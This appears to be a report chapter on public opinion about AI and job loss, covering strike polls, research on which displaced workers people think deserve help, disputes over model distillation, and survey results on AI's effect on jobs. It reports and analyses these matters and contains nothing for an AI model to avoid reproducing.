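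Several survey respondents described the same kind of loss. One had written papers around proofs that AI discovered and thought them good for a CV, but was "not proud of them". Another feared that AI had made papers from earlier years less valuable, because a model could now produce many of them from one prompt. Others were less troubled. One, who had never cared much about being first to a result, wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." AI therefore threatens mathematicians' identity more if they valued finding the proof than if they valued having the answer.

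Money can replace a lost income much more easily than a lost identity. New York's printers accepted automation in return for jobs for life. A similar guarantee would remove a postdoc's fear of unemployment, but it would not restore the experience of solving a problem that nobody else could. Members of the association who promise to work without AI can keep doing mathematics the way they enjoy, but a model may produce the result first.

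Young mathematicians face both losses. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 of AI use for a professor, and had no faith that the postdoc would be chosen. A tenured professor can refuse to use AI and still be paid, while a graduate student who refuses may have fewer papers than other applicants for the same job.

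## Who gets sympathy when work is automated

Mathematicians could not stop OpenAI from solving their problems, so their protests depended on whether other people cared. The same is true of any group that appeals to voters, customers or other unions. The public may sympathise with people who lose work to a machine. Those workers may or may not sympathise with an AI company that says a rival has copied its product. Members of one threatened occupation may or may not sympathise with members of another.

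### Polls on strikes over automation

Most Americans sided with Hollywood's writers and actors when they went on strike in 2023. Gallup's *More in U.S. See Unions Strengthening and Want It That Way* (2023) reports that 72 percent sympathised more with the writers and 19 percent more with the studios. A September poll, AP-NORC's *Half of the public approve writers and actors striking against Hollywood studios* (2023), found a smaller majority, 55 percent, on the side of the writers and actors. Only 3 percent sided with the studios, according to NBC Washington's *Hollywood actor and writer strikes have broad support among Americans*.

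The dockworkers' strike of October 2024 got less support. On its second day, YouGov (2024) told 3,409 adults that the dispute was about pay and automation and asked which side they favoured. The union led by 35 percent to 19, and nearly half of respondents did not choose a side. AP-NORC's *Many support the UAW strike against the automakers* (2023) found a similar level of support for car workers, whose 2023 strike was mainly about pay and hours, but less support for their employers.

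| Strikers | Poll | With workers | With employers | Both, neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Gallup, August 2023 | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| Actors | Gallup, August 2023 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Writers and actors | AP-NORC, September 2023 | 55% | 3% | 42% |
| Car workers | AP-NORC, October 2023 | 36% | 9% | 53% |
| Dockworkers | YouGov, October 2024 | 35% | 19% | 46% |

The pollsters worded their questions differently, and some made it easier to avoid taking sides, so it is fairer to compare only the people who chose a side. About two-thirds of them backed the dockworkers, while about four-fifths backed the writers in Gallup's poll and the car workers in AP-NORC's.

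This support may have had little to do with dislike of automation. In the same Gallup poll, 67 percent of Americans approved of labour unions in general, so support for the writers and actors was about what any union could expect. Three in four people sided with the car workers, who were negotiating but not yet on strike. When AP-NORC asked directly about AI, about half of adults thought it would be good to stop studios from replacing writers with it.

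The support was also shallow. Four in ten people were neutral about the Hollywood strikes, and many said they would not consider boycotting films, cancelling a streaming service or giving to a strike fund. Similarly, in 1930, supporters of the musicians' union joined a league but kept going to sound films.

Sympathy with strikers also depends on party, though less than one might expect. About half of Republicans disliked unions in a September 2023 poll by YouGov (2023), yet more Republicans sided with the writers and actors (37 percent) than with the studios (20 percent). In December 2024 Donald Trump backed the dockworkers, saying that the money saved by automation is "nowhere near" the harm it does to American workers (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Backs US Dockworkers Poised to Strike Over Automation*, 2024).

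The dockworkers were at a disadvantage because a port strike can empty shops, whereas a writers' strike delays television programmes. Just before the port strike, a poll for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the main American business lobby, found that 57 percent of voters wanted the government to act to keep the ports open during negotiations, and roughly 20 percent were opposed. Voters who wanted the government to act could still have wanted the union to win. FreightWaves' *US Chamber finds voters want Biden to halt potential port strike* reports that the Chamber was using the result to press President Biden to intervene.

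The dockworkers' pay was another disadvantage. *The dockworkers go on strike* (Saul, 2024) collects commentary from the left and right, including one columnist's claim that a typical dockworker makes over $200,000 a year. That is close to Saul's figure for the Pacific coast, where a different union was not on strike. The strikers' top hourly rate came to about $81,000 a year before overtime. Harold Meyerson, a columnist who thought their demands were justified, still doubted that people on such pay would win as much sympathy as other strikers.

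### Who people think deserves help

Researchers who study the welfare state have a more systematic account of these judgements. They call a person's perceived claim to help "deservingness", and find that people judge it by five criteria:

- control: whether the person is to blame for the situation;
- attitude: whether they seem grateful and cooperative;
- reciprocity: what they have contributed, or will contribute, to society;
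- identity: whether they belong to the same group as the person judging;
- need: how badly off they are.

Professionals get less sympathy because people see them as less in need. Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,916 Americans in October 2024 for *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education*. Each respondent saw pairs of imaginary workers who had recently lost full-time jobs paying about $60,000 a year, and chose which worker in each pair should get more government income support. The workers differed at random in age, sex, education and their parents' social class.

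A college degree reduced a worker's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. That average includes pairs of workers with the same education. If those were half of all pairs, a graduate was chosen over a non-graduate about 40 percent of the time. Parents' class mattered more. Workers from upper-class families were about 40 points less likely to be chosen than workers from lower-class families who had lost the same income.

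People seem to penalise graduates mainly because they expect them to find another job. Respondents who strongly believed this penalised a degree more than twice as much as the others did. Diessner and colleagues showed half of their sample a short text about how computers, email and smartphones had benefited graduates, which increased the penalty by 2.6 points.

They left AI out of that text because economists do not yet agree on who benefits from it. If AI makes it hard for graduates to find work, the public may start to see them as needier. Diessner and colleagues expect such beliefs to change slowly, so people may judge a programmer who loses a job in 2026 by how easily programmers found work in 2016.

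Sympathy also depends on why the worker lost the job. Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022), in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, told Americans about a worker who had lost a job to a machine, a foreign worker or another American. People blamed the worker less when the job had gone to a machine or a foreign worker, and those who blamed the worker less were more willing to support unemployment benefits. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, found that Americans see more of a role for politicians in preventing layoffs caused by automation or offshoring than in preventing those caused by an ordinary bankruptcy.

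AI often makes the cause of a job loss harder to identify. If a firm keeps one translator who uses AI and dismisses another who doesn't, the second has lost work to both a machine and a colleague. Observers who notice only the colleague may decide that the dismissed translator should have learned to use the tool. People who lose their jobs when AI augments their colleagues could therefore also lose much of the public's sympathy.

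People also judge a robot differently when it takes someone else's job. TUM's *Study assesses psychological impact of job losses through technology* describes 11 studies by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni, with more than 2,000 participants in Europe and North America. Most participants preferred that other workers be replaced by people rather than robots, but when they imagined losing their own job, most preferred to be replaced by a robot. Constangy's *People are weird*, a law firm's summary, puts these majorities at 67 and 60 percent. The researchers attribute the preference for a robot in one's own case to people comparing themselves less with machines, so that losing to one does less damage to their self-worth. Fuchs suggested that workers' representatives might therefore resist automation less than outsourcing. Mathematicians who had built their identity on solving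 problems seem to be an exception, since many did compare themselves with the model.

There is less evidence on whether people favour particular occupations. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave some people news about technology's effect on routine jobs and others news about its effect on white-collar jobs. They expected people to want more regulation when the news concerned their own kind of work. The news made only a modest difference on average, though people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI.

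### OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly cost far less to train. OpenAI said it had "some evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). OpenAI said this might have broken its terms of service.

Critics of OpenAI found its complaint about DeepSeek very funny. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* included a long line of typed laughter and pointed out that OpenAI had also gathered data without authorisation, sometimes against websites' terms of service. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says DeepSeek Used Its Work Without Permission to Create an AI* compared the company to a school bully who complains that another bully has taken the lunch he stole. It quoted the technology writer Ed Zitron, who called OpenAI's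 people "hypocritical little babies", and a Bluesky user who wrote that OpenAI had taken "our data without asking".

These jokes are weak evidence of what writers and artists in general thought. The people Tangermann quotes by name mocking OpenAI write about technology for a living, and someone who found its complaint reasonable had little reason to post about it. Still, the deservingness criteria suggest why a creative worker might have laughed. OpenAI was rich, it had taken other people's work without asking, and it was building tools that could replace them. The criteria come from research on individuals who need welfare, so this is only an analogy.

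AI companies made more detailed complaints in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

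Reactions were more divided this time. Just Security, a website about national security law, accepted the companies' account and concluded that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Lichtenberg (2026), reporting Anthropic's accusation for Fortune, placed it within a long debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins".

### Whether the hypocrisy argument works

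The critics' argument has three steps:

1. AI companies trained their models on our work without our permission.
2. They defended this as fair.
3. So they cannot object when another company trains on the output of their models.

The first step is largely true. The companies have bought licences for some material, but as 404 Media notes, they don't deny taking the rest and say they were allowed to. That claim is also the second step, and the courts have not settled whether it is right. The third step follows only if the two kinds of copying are alike in the ways that matter.

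One difference is that customers of OpenAI and Anthropic agree to conditions when they open an account, while someone who buys a novel in a shop agrees to nothing with the author and only has to obey copyright law. A company can therefore argue both that anyone may learn from a published book and that its customers must follow the terms they accepted. This defence is weaker for websites, because many had terms that prohibited automated copying, and a company that ignored those terms can't easily insist on its own.

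Another difference is deception. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that start-ups and academics commonly trained on the output of commercial models too. Anthropic's objection in 2026 was partly to the fake accounts. In 2025 a judge had likewise objected to how Anthropic got its material, allowing it to train on books but not to download them from pirate sites. Anthropic's complaint is consistent with that ruling, but authors whose books it pirated have little reason to sympathize.

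The two cases are most alike in their commercial effect. DeepSeek allegedly used OpenAI's output to build a cheaper substitute for OpenAI's product. Illustrators say the makers of image generators did the same with their work. If OpenAI objects to a competitor profiting from its investment without paying, it has accepted the principle behind the illustrators' complaint.

The argument therefore applies better to OpenAI's complaint of January 2025 than to Anthropic's of 2026, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek did nothing wrong in either case. A burglar whose house is burgled is still a victim, and the police should still look for the second burglar. A hypocrite's complaint can still be true, but people are less willing to help, and the complainer has to find a rule that covers both their own conduct and the conduct they object to.

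The critics have to be consistent as well. Someone who believes that training without permission is always wrong can laugh at OpenAI, but should object to DeepSeek too rather than cheer for it, because its model would then contain the artists' work at second hand.

### Warnings from the people who build AI

In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Think Digital Partners' *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI driven job disruption* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten respondents in a British survey agreed with the prediction, and that 57 percent thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment.

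The survey measured whether people believed the forecast, not what they thought of Amodei for making it. There are reasons to expect such forecasts to reduce goodwill toward AI companies. People who believe the prediction have a reason to resent the company helping to bring it about. People who don't believe it may take it for advertising, since employers could save on wages if AI did half of all junior office work.

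Amodei's reply, given to Axios in May 2025, is that the companies producing this technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming. That is a good reason to speak, because an accurate warning helps a student choose a degree or a government plan unemployment benefits. The fall in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations is in the direction he predicted, though so far much smaller than his forecast.

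But by being honest, a company can rebut only the accusation that it misled people. A chemical company that warns residents its plant will leak treats them better than one that says nothing, but they can still ask why it is running the plant and who will pay for the damage. An AI company that expects to put people out of work faces the same questions about compensation.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

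In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, who pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Prosecutors say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

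Prosecutors say the man had written about his opposition to AI companies. People oppose those companies for many reasons, including fear that AI will endanger humanity, and ABC7's account does not connect the attack with lost work, so counting it as resistance by a threatened occupation would be a mistake. Yorkshire's croppers, by contrast, murdered William Horsfall in 1812 over machines that were taking their trade.

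The Luddites also chose particular machines to break. Modern anti-technology extremists tend to see all technology as one "mega-machine", according to *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) from GNET, a research network that studies extremism online. Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995, wanted to bring down the whole industrial system, so no agreement about pay or staffing could have satisfied him.

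GNET cites research that found a strong association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The fear may not cause the support, since people who distrust institutions in general may be more inclined to both. Someone who approves of political violence in a survey also may not approve of this attack, let alone commit one.

### The charge of selective concern

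Earlier waves of automation mainly threatened routine manual work, but now office workers are more worried. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study that includes British and American workers, found that 40 percent of white-collar workers were concerned that AI would replace them, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. This worry has led critics to accuse professionals of calling it progress when machines replaced cashiers and factory workers, and recognizing the harm only when their own work was at risk.

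Some voters clearly enjoy the reversal between manual workers and professionals. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* quotes remarks such as "AI will never turn a wrench" and advice not to look down on blue-collar work. But the reversal is only partial. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports that four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000.

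In his newsletter on the port strike, Saul was unusually open about his concern for one group of workers and not another. He had supported the writers and actors in 2023, but he opposed the dockworkers' stand on automation and distinguished between "fighting for workers and fighting against the tide". One of his reasons was that port machinery already existed, while the threat from AI was still hypothetical. By 2026 AI could draft a script and imitate an actor, so the same reason would now count against the writers and actors.

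He also argued that restrictions on port machines raise prices for everyone. This is a better reason, because ports handle goods that nearly everybody buys. But limits on AI in film-making also cost somebody money, so the two cases differ only in degree. He prefers human staff in call centres only because he thinks robots do the job badly.

Surveys only partly support the charge. *What is Work For?* finds that workers who care most about status worry a lot about their own jobs and less about AI's effects on society. But British and American workers as a whole think AI is worse for society than for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with purely selfish concern. In the experiment by Diessner and colleagues, respondents with degrees also preferred to give government help to the worker without one. This counts against the idea that graduates don't care about factory workers, though it doesn't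 prove they would pay higher taxes to help them, since their survey answers didn't commit them to paying anything.

Professionals can also point out that a postdoc who was a child when a factory closed can't be blamed for ignoring it, and that some professionals campaigned for factory workers while others told them to retrain. AI may threaten many occupations at once, which would leave displaced people with fewer jobs to move to than the telephone operators had. That would make the current threat worse for society, but it would not make a cashier's lost job matter less than a lawyer's.

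Even when the charge is fair, it has the same limit as the charge against OpenAI. A lawyer who was indifferent to cashiers may still be right that AI is harming junior lawyers, but the lawyer should apply the same rule to both groups. Someone who wants notice, severance pay and retraining for lawyers can support the same for cashiers without weakening the argument much. A licence that keeps machines out of legal work is harder to justify to a cashier, who never had that protection and will pay the lawyer's fees.

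## What surveys find about AI and jobs

People often confuse three questions that polls ask about AI: whether it will reduce the number of jobs, whether it will take the respondent's own job, and whether it is good or bad. In 2026 about seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, about three in ten workers feared losing their own, and a little over half took a negative view of AI as a whole.

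### Whether AI is good or bad

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys for the research website Our World in Data. All five used random samples, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly biased. Each survey found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended on the answer options.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37 percent of respondents chose the middle option, "equally concerned and excited". ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers an Ipsos poll in which nearly everyone took a side. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the result of a Quinnipiac University telephone poll that asked about daily life.

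| Poll | Adults surveyed | What it asked about AI | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | Whether its growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 | Whether it will do more harm or good in their daily lives | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 | Whether it is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |
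| Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 | Whether it is good or bad for them personally | 49% | 50% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's poll, but by less than three to two on Ipsos's question about society. The share of negative answers is similar in both, so the difference comes almost entirely from the share of positive answers. Many people who feel equally concerned and excited would probably call AI good for society if they had to choose. The questions also measure different attitudes, since someone can worry about a technology and still think it does more good than harm.

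The trend depends on the pollster too. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has hardly moved since. The share who were more excited fell from 18 percent to 9 percent over the five years. Quinnipiac instead found that the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Americans clearly think worse of AI than they did in 2021, but it is less clear that their overall view was still getting worse in 2026.

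A new monthly index from Axios and the polling company CivicScience stood at 42 out of 100 in October 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, explains that the index combines six measures, including views on society, economic growth, jobs and new data centres, so the score does not mean that 42 percent of Americans like AI. More than 7,300 adults answered online. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 points on economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on job creation. The single score hides this contrast, and would stay the same if people became more hopeful about growth and more pessimistic about jobs by the same amount.

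### Jobs in general and one's own job

In a June 2026 Pew survey, 71 percent of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, 5 percent expected more and 10 percent expected little difference. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about "job opportunities for people" without setting a date, and 70 percent expected a decrease.

Far fewer workers fear for their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete. Gallup asked about technology in general, so the figure may include workers who were thinking of robots or ordinary software. Quinnipiac asked specifically about AI and found 30 percent of employed adults very or somewhat concerned, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make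 their jobs obsolete?*

| Question | Earlier result | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs in 20 years (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% |
| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% in 2025 | 70% |
| Own job may become obsolete because of technology (Gallup) | 13% in 2017, 20% in 2025 | 27% |
| Own job may become obsolete because of AI (Quinnipiac) | 21% in 2025 | 30% |

The Gallup figure for 2017 comes from Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Fear of obsolescence rose as much in the latest year as it had over the previous eight. Quinnipiac found a similar result, so Gallup's rise is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to judge how quickly expectations about jobs in general changed, because Quinnipiac's starting figure was lower than the one Pew had found months earlier.

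There would be a large gap between the share of workers who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and the share who worry about losing their own, even if everyone judged the risk correctly. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that workers are deceiving themselves, as people sometimes assume. Suppose AI will eliminate 10 of every 100 jobs, and all 100 workers know this but not which jobs will go. All 100 should tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs. Each has a 10 percent chance of losing their own, so many would reasonably say they are not worried.

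The questions also cover different people and periods. Pew's includes students and pensioners and covers the next 20 years, by which time many of today's workers will have retired. Questions about a worker's own job leave out graduates who were never hired. If employers cut posts mainly by not filling them, as the evidence on hiring suggests, the number of jobs can fall a lot while most current workers keep theirs.

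Pew Research Center (2025) asked workers about their own long-run job opportunities, and 32 percent expected AI to reduce them. When Quinnipiac asked a narrower question a few months later, 21 percent said their current job might become obsolete. Pew also found that 52 percent of workers were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace, so some of them were worried about other people or about things besides losing opportunities.

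### Age, education, occupation and party

Views of AI have changed most among young Americans. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years. In Gallup's poll, 34 percent of workers aged 18 to 44 feared becoming obsolete, compared with 19 percent of older workers. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 81 percent of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2008, told Quinnipiac they expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers. Young people's greater pessimism fits the payroll evidence that most of the job losses have been among new workers.

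Education makes less difference to workers' fears about AI than one might expect for a technology that does office work. Fear of obsolescence rose among workers with and without college degrees, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on the Gallup poll. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which graduates were the most worried about jobs. They were also the heaviest users of AI, so using it had not reassured them.

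There is less evidence on occupation. British and American office workers worry more about being replaced than manual workers do, but they don't seem more likely to support regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant link between occupation and agreement that AI requires regulation. It suggests that people in all kinds of work share the worry about jobs. Another possibility is that people want regulation for reasons unrelated to jobs, since the question did not mention jobs.

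Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Democrats more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2025, while the Republican share had fallen nine points since 2023. By June 2026 the figures were 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans. The gap is wider on some other questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The parties are closer on employment. Majorities of both told Ipsos there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, while 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of greater economic inequality.

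### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a Pew survey of 37 countries. In the median country, 46 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 9 percent expected more and 25 percent were not sure, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Only South Korea and Australia, both at 76 percent, were more pessimistic than the United States. In Nigeria, 27 percent expected more jobs and 26 percent expected fewer.

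People in poorer countries are less likely to expect AI to cause job losses, but they aren't necessarily more optimistic. In many middle-income countries, people with less money and education were less likely to predict losses, mainly because more of them had no firm view. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people answered "not sure" than "fewer jobs".

Answers to the three questions can differ widely, as they do in South Korea. South Koreans were among the most likely to expect fewer jobs in 2026, yet *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) reports that only 16 percent of them were more concerned than excited about AI a year earlier. Opinion could have changed in between, but probably not by enough to explain the 60-point gap. Many South Koreans apparently expect AI to reduce employment but are not more concerned than excited about it.

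Lundgren and Tallberg found high support for regulation in every country they surveyed. It was highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in South Africa and India, where most people still leaned towards it. Their samples were balanced by age, gender and education but came from online panels, so they may over-represent people who are comfortable with technology, especially in poorer countries.

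### Where opinion is favourable

People tend to be more favourable to AI when a question names a particular use and a person stays in charge. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans were generally willing to let AI do administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed the results. Translating for patients had the most support and deciding insurance claims had the least. However, 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI being part of tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable.

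Half of Americans, including 57 percent of Republicans, told Ipsos that AI was good for them personally. Thirty-four percent of Americans saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, Jones (2026) reports that employees who use AI say they work faster and more creatively. But AI users were more likely to have good jobs already, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how the tools would affect everyone else.

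### What people want done

An AP-NORC poll in autumn 2026 found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workers, and a similar share said the same about keeping AI under human control. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

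People who share these goals may disagree about how to reach them. Someone who wants the government to protect workers might favour retraining, a tax on automation or a limit on layoffs. In April 2026, Change Research asked voters what people should do for income and purpose if AI does more of the work, and nearly 1,000 wrote an answer. Many suggested caring for others or learning a skilled trade, and some questioned whether people should have to depend on earned income. Because the question was about what people should do, respondents may have thought more about new jobs than about new laws.

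In May 2017, years before ChatGPT, Pew asked Americans about more specific policies for a future in which machines could do much of the work people do. Some 85 percent favoured restricting machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. Support for limits was lower when Pew included the employer's side of the argument. In that question, 58 percent wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could automate, while 41 percent said businesses were justified in replacing people if machines did the work better and more cheaply. The 58 percent objected on principle, at least in a survey, because they chose limits after reading that the machines might be better.

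Support was lower still when the question mentioned higher taxes. In the same survey, 60 percent favoured a guaranteed income that would cover basic needs, but 50 percent said the government should look after displaced workers even if that meant much higher taxes, while 49 percent said individuals should look after themselves. The questions also differed in other ways, so the ten-point drop is only a rough measure of how much the tax mattered.

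People seem more willing to accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory plans, some aimed at safety and others at innovation. People chose the safety plans about 56 percent of the time and the innovation plans about 44 percent. The preference for safety was weaker among people with high incomes, good education and professional or managerial jobs. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by companies.

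None of these answers committed respondents to a financial loss. A respondent can support slower AI development without considering whether they would accept more expensive products or a smaller pension fund as a result.

### How strong the hostility is and how much of it concerns jobs

Ipsos measured how strongly people feel about AI by letting them call it "extremely" good or bad for society. Seventeen percent chose "extremely bad" and 2 percent chose "extremely good." Another 40 percent chose a milder form of "bad," bringing the total who called AI bad to 57 percent. The question did not measure whether the people who chose "extremely bad" would change their vote over AI or care more about rent and health care.

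It is also hard to tell how much of the hostility is about work. When Ipsos listed possible harms, 73 percent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. Most respondents must have chosen several harms, so the percentages do not show which one mattered most to them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who answered the AP-NORC poll, named job losses, including his own, as his main concern, but also mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

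Pew's results suggest that fear of job losses is only part of the explanation for concern about AI. Americans aged 65 and over are the age group most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (59 percent) but least likely to expect fewer jobs (63 percent), and most of them do not have jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of all adults expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points, while the share mainly concerned about AI rose by one. If fear of job losses were the main cause of concern, the two shares should have risen by more similar amounts. A better test would change what people know about job losses and measure whether their views of AI change too.

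## What moves people's views of AI and job loss

Polls can show that people who dislike AI also worry about jobs, but not whether the worry causes the dislike. To find causes, researchers change one thing, such as how well a machine works or who takes over a job, and see whether people's answers change. The largest changes have come from asking people to imagine a machine that does the job better than a person.

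### How well the machine works

In October 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School published *Performance or Principle*, a working paper that tries to separate objections to AI's performance from objections on principle. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Each person read the official titles and descriptions of 10 occupations, picked at random from 940. For each occupation, they said whether AI should help the workers or fully automate their core tasks, given what it could do at the time. Then they imagined an AI that outperformed people at those tasks for much less money, and answered again.

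Most raters supported automation in 30 percent of the occupations (about 282) with the AI of 2025, and in 58 percent (about 548) with the better and cheaper AI. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Chinese university's repost of a Harvard article, reports that 94 percent favoured AI as an assistant from the start, so those views had little room to change.

Friis and Riley also used seven questions to measure whether people thought AI was wrong for an occupation however well it worked. One was whether the job "should remain off-limits to machines". They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, and classed automation of an occupation as morally repugnant only if its score was above the midpoint of 4 by more than chance could explain. About 12 percent of occupations qualified. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the highest and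 lowest scores.

| High scores | | Low scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Funeral directors and artists are also in the protected group. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that these jobs tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. The low score for switchboard operators suggests that such judgements may depend partly on habit. Machines took over most of that job long ago, and few people now see anything wrong with it.

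Even with the better AI, 42 percent of occupations did not get majority support for automation. If all the protected jobs are among them, about 30 percent of occupations are ones that most people would not automate but do not clearly consider wrong to automate. The 42 percent includes nuclear reactor operators, sports doctors and bakers. Some respondents may not have believed that AI could run a reactor better than people.

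The totals are more reliable than the result for any one job, because each occupation had only about 25 raters. If 45 percent of all Americans wanted to automate a job, there would still be about a 31 percent chance that most of 25 randomly chosen raters did. Another weakness is that everyone considered present AI first and better AI second, so they may have thought their answers were supposed to change. But if that were the only reason their answers changed, they would have become more willing to automate the clergy too, and they did not.

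Friis and Riley did not ask people about their own jobs. Riley concedes that people may be less comfortable with automation "when it actually starts happening".

AI has improved greatly since Friis and Riley's survey, which allows a rough check on their prediction. If poor performance were the main obstacle, hostility to AI should have fallen by now, but the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023. This doesn't refute Friis and Riley, because answers to such general questions also reflect fears about hacking and loss of control. Their result better explains which jobs people would give to machines than how people feel about AI as a whole.

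A smaller survey also found that people's approval of AI depends on the job it would do. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (not) use AI?*, asked 197 people whether particular AI systems should exist. Half considered systems that would do a worker's job, and half considered systems for personal health, such as a nutrition planner. Averaged over the five systems in each group, about 59 percent approved of the systems that would replace workers and 84 percent approved of the health systems. But 83 percent approved of an AI that did IT support, while only 38 percent approved of an AI primary school teacher. People were almost evenly divided on an AI lawyer. Participants who rejected a system were more likely to say that it was inherently wrong, while those who accepted one were more likely to weigh costs and benefits.

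People can also feel differently about automating different tasks within one job. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications staff about their own use of AI. One academic was happy for it to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". People who want to keep an occupation human may therefore still accept automating many of its tasks.

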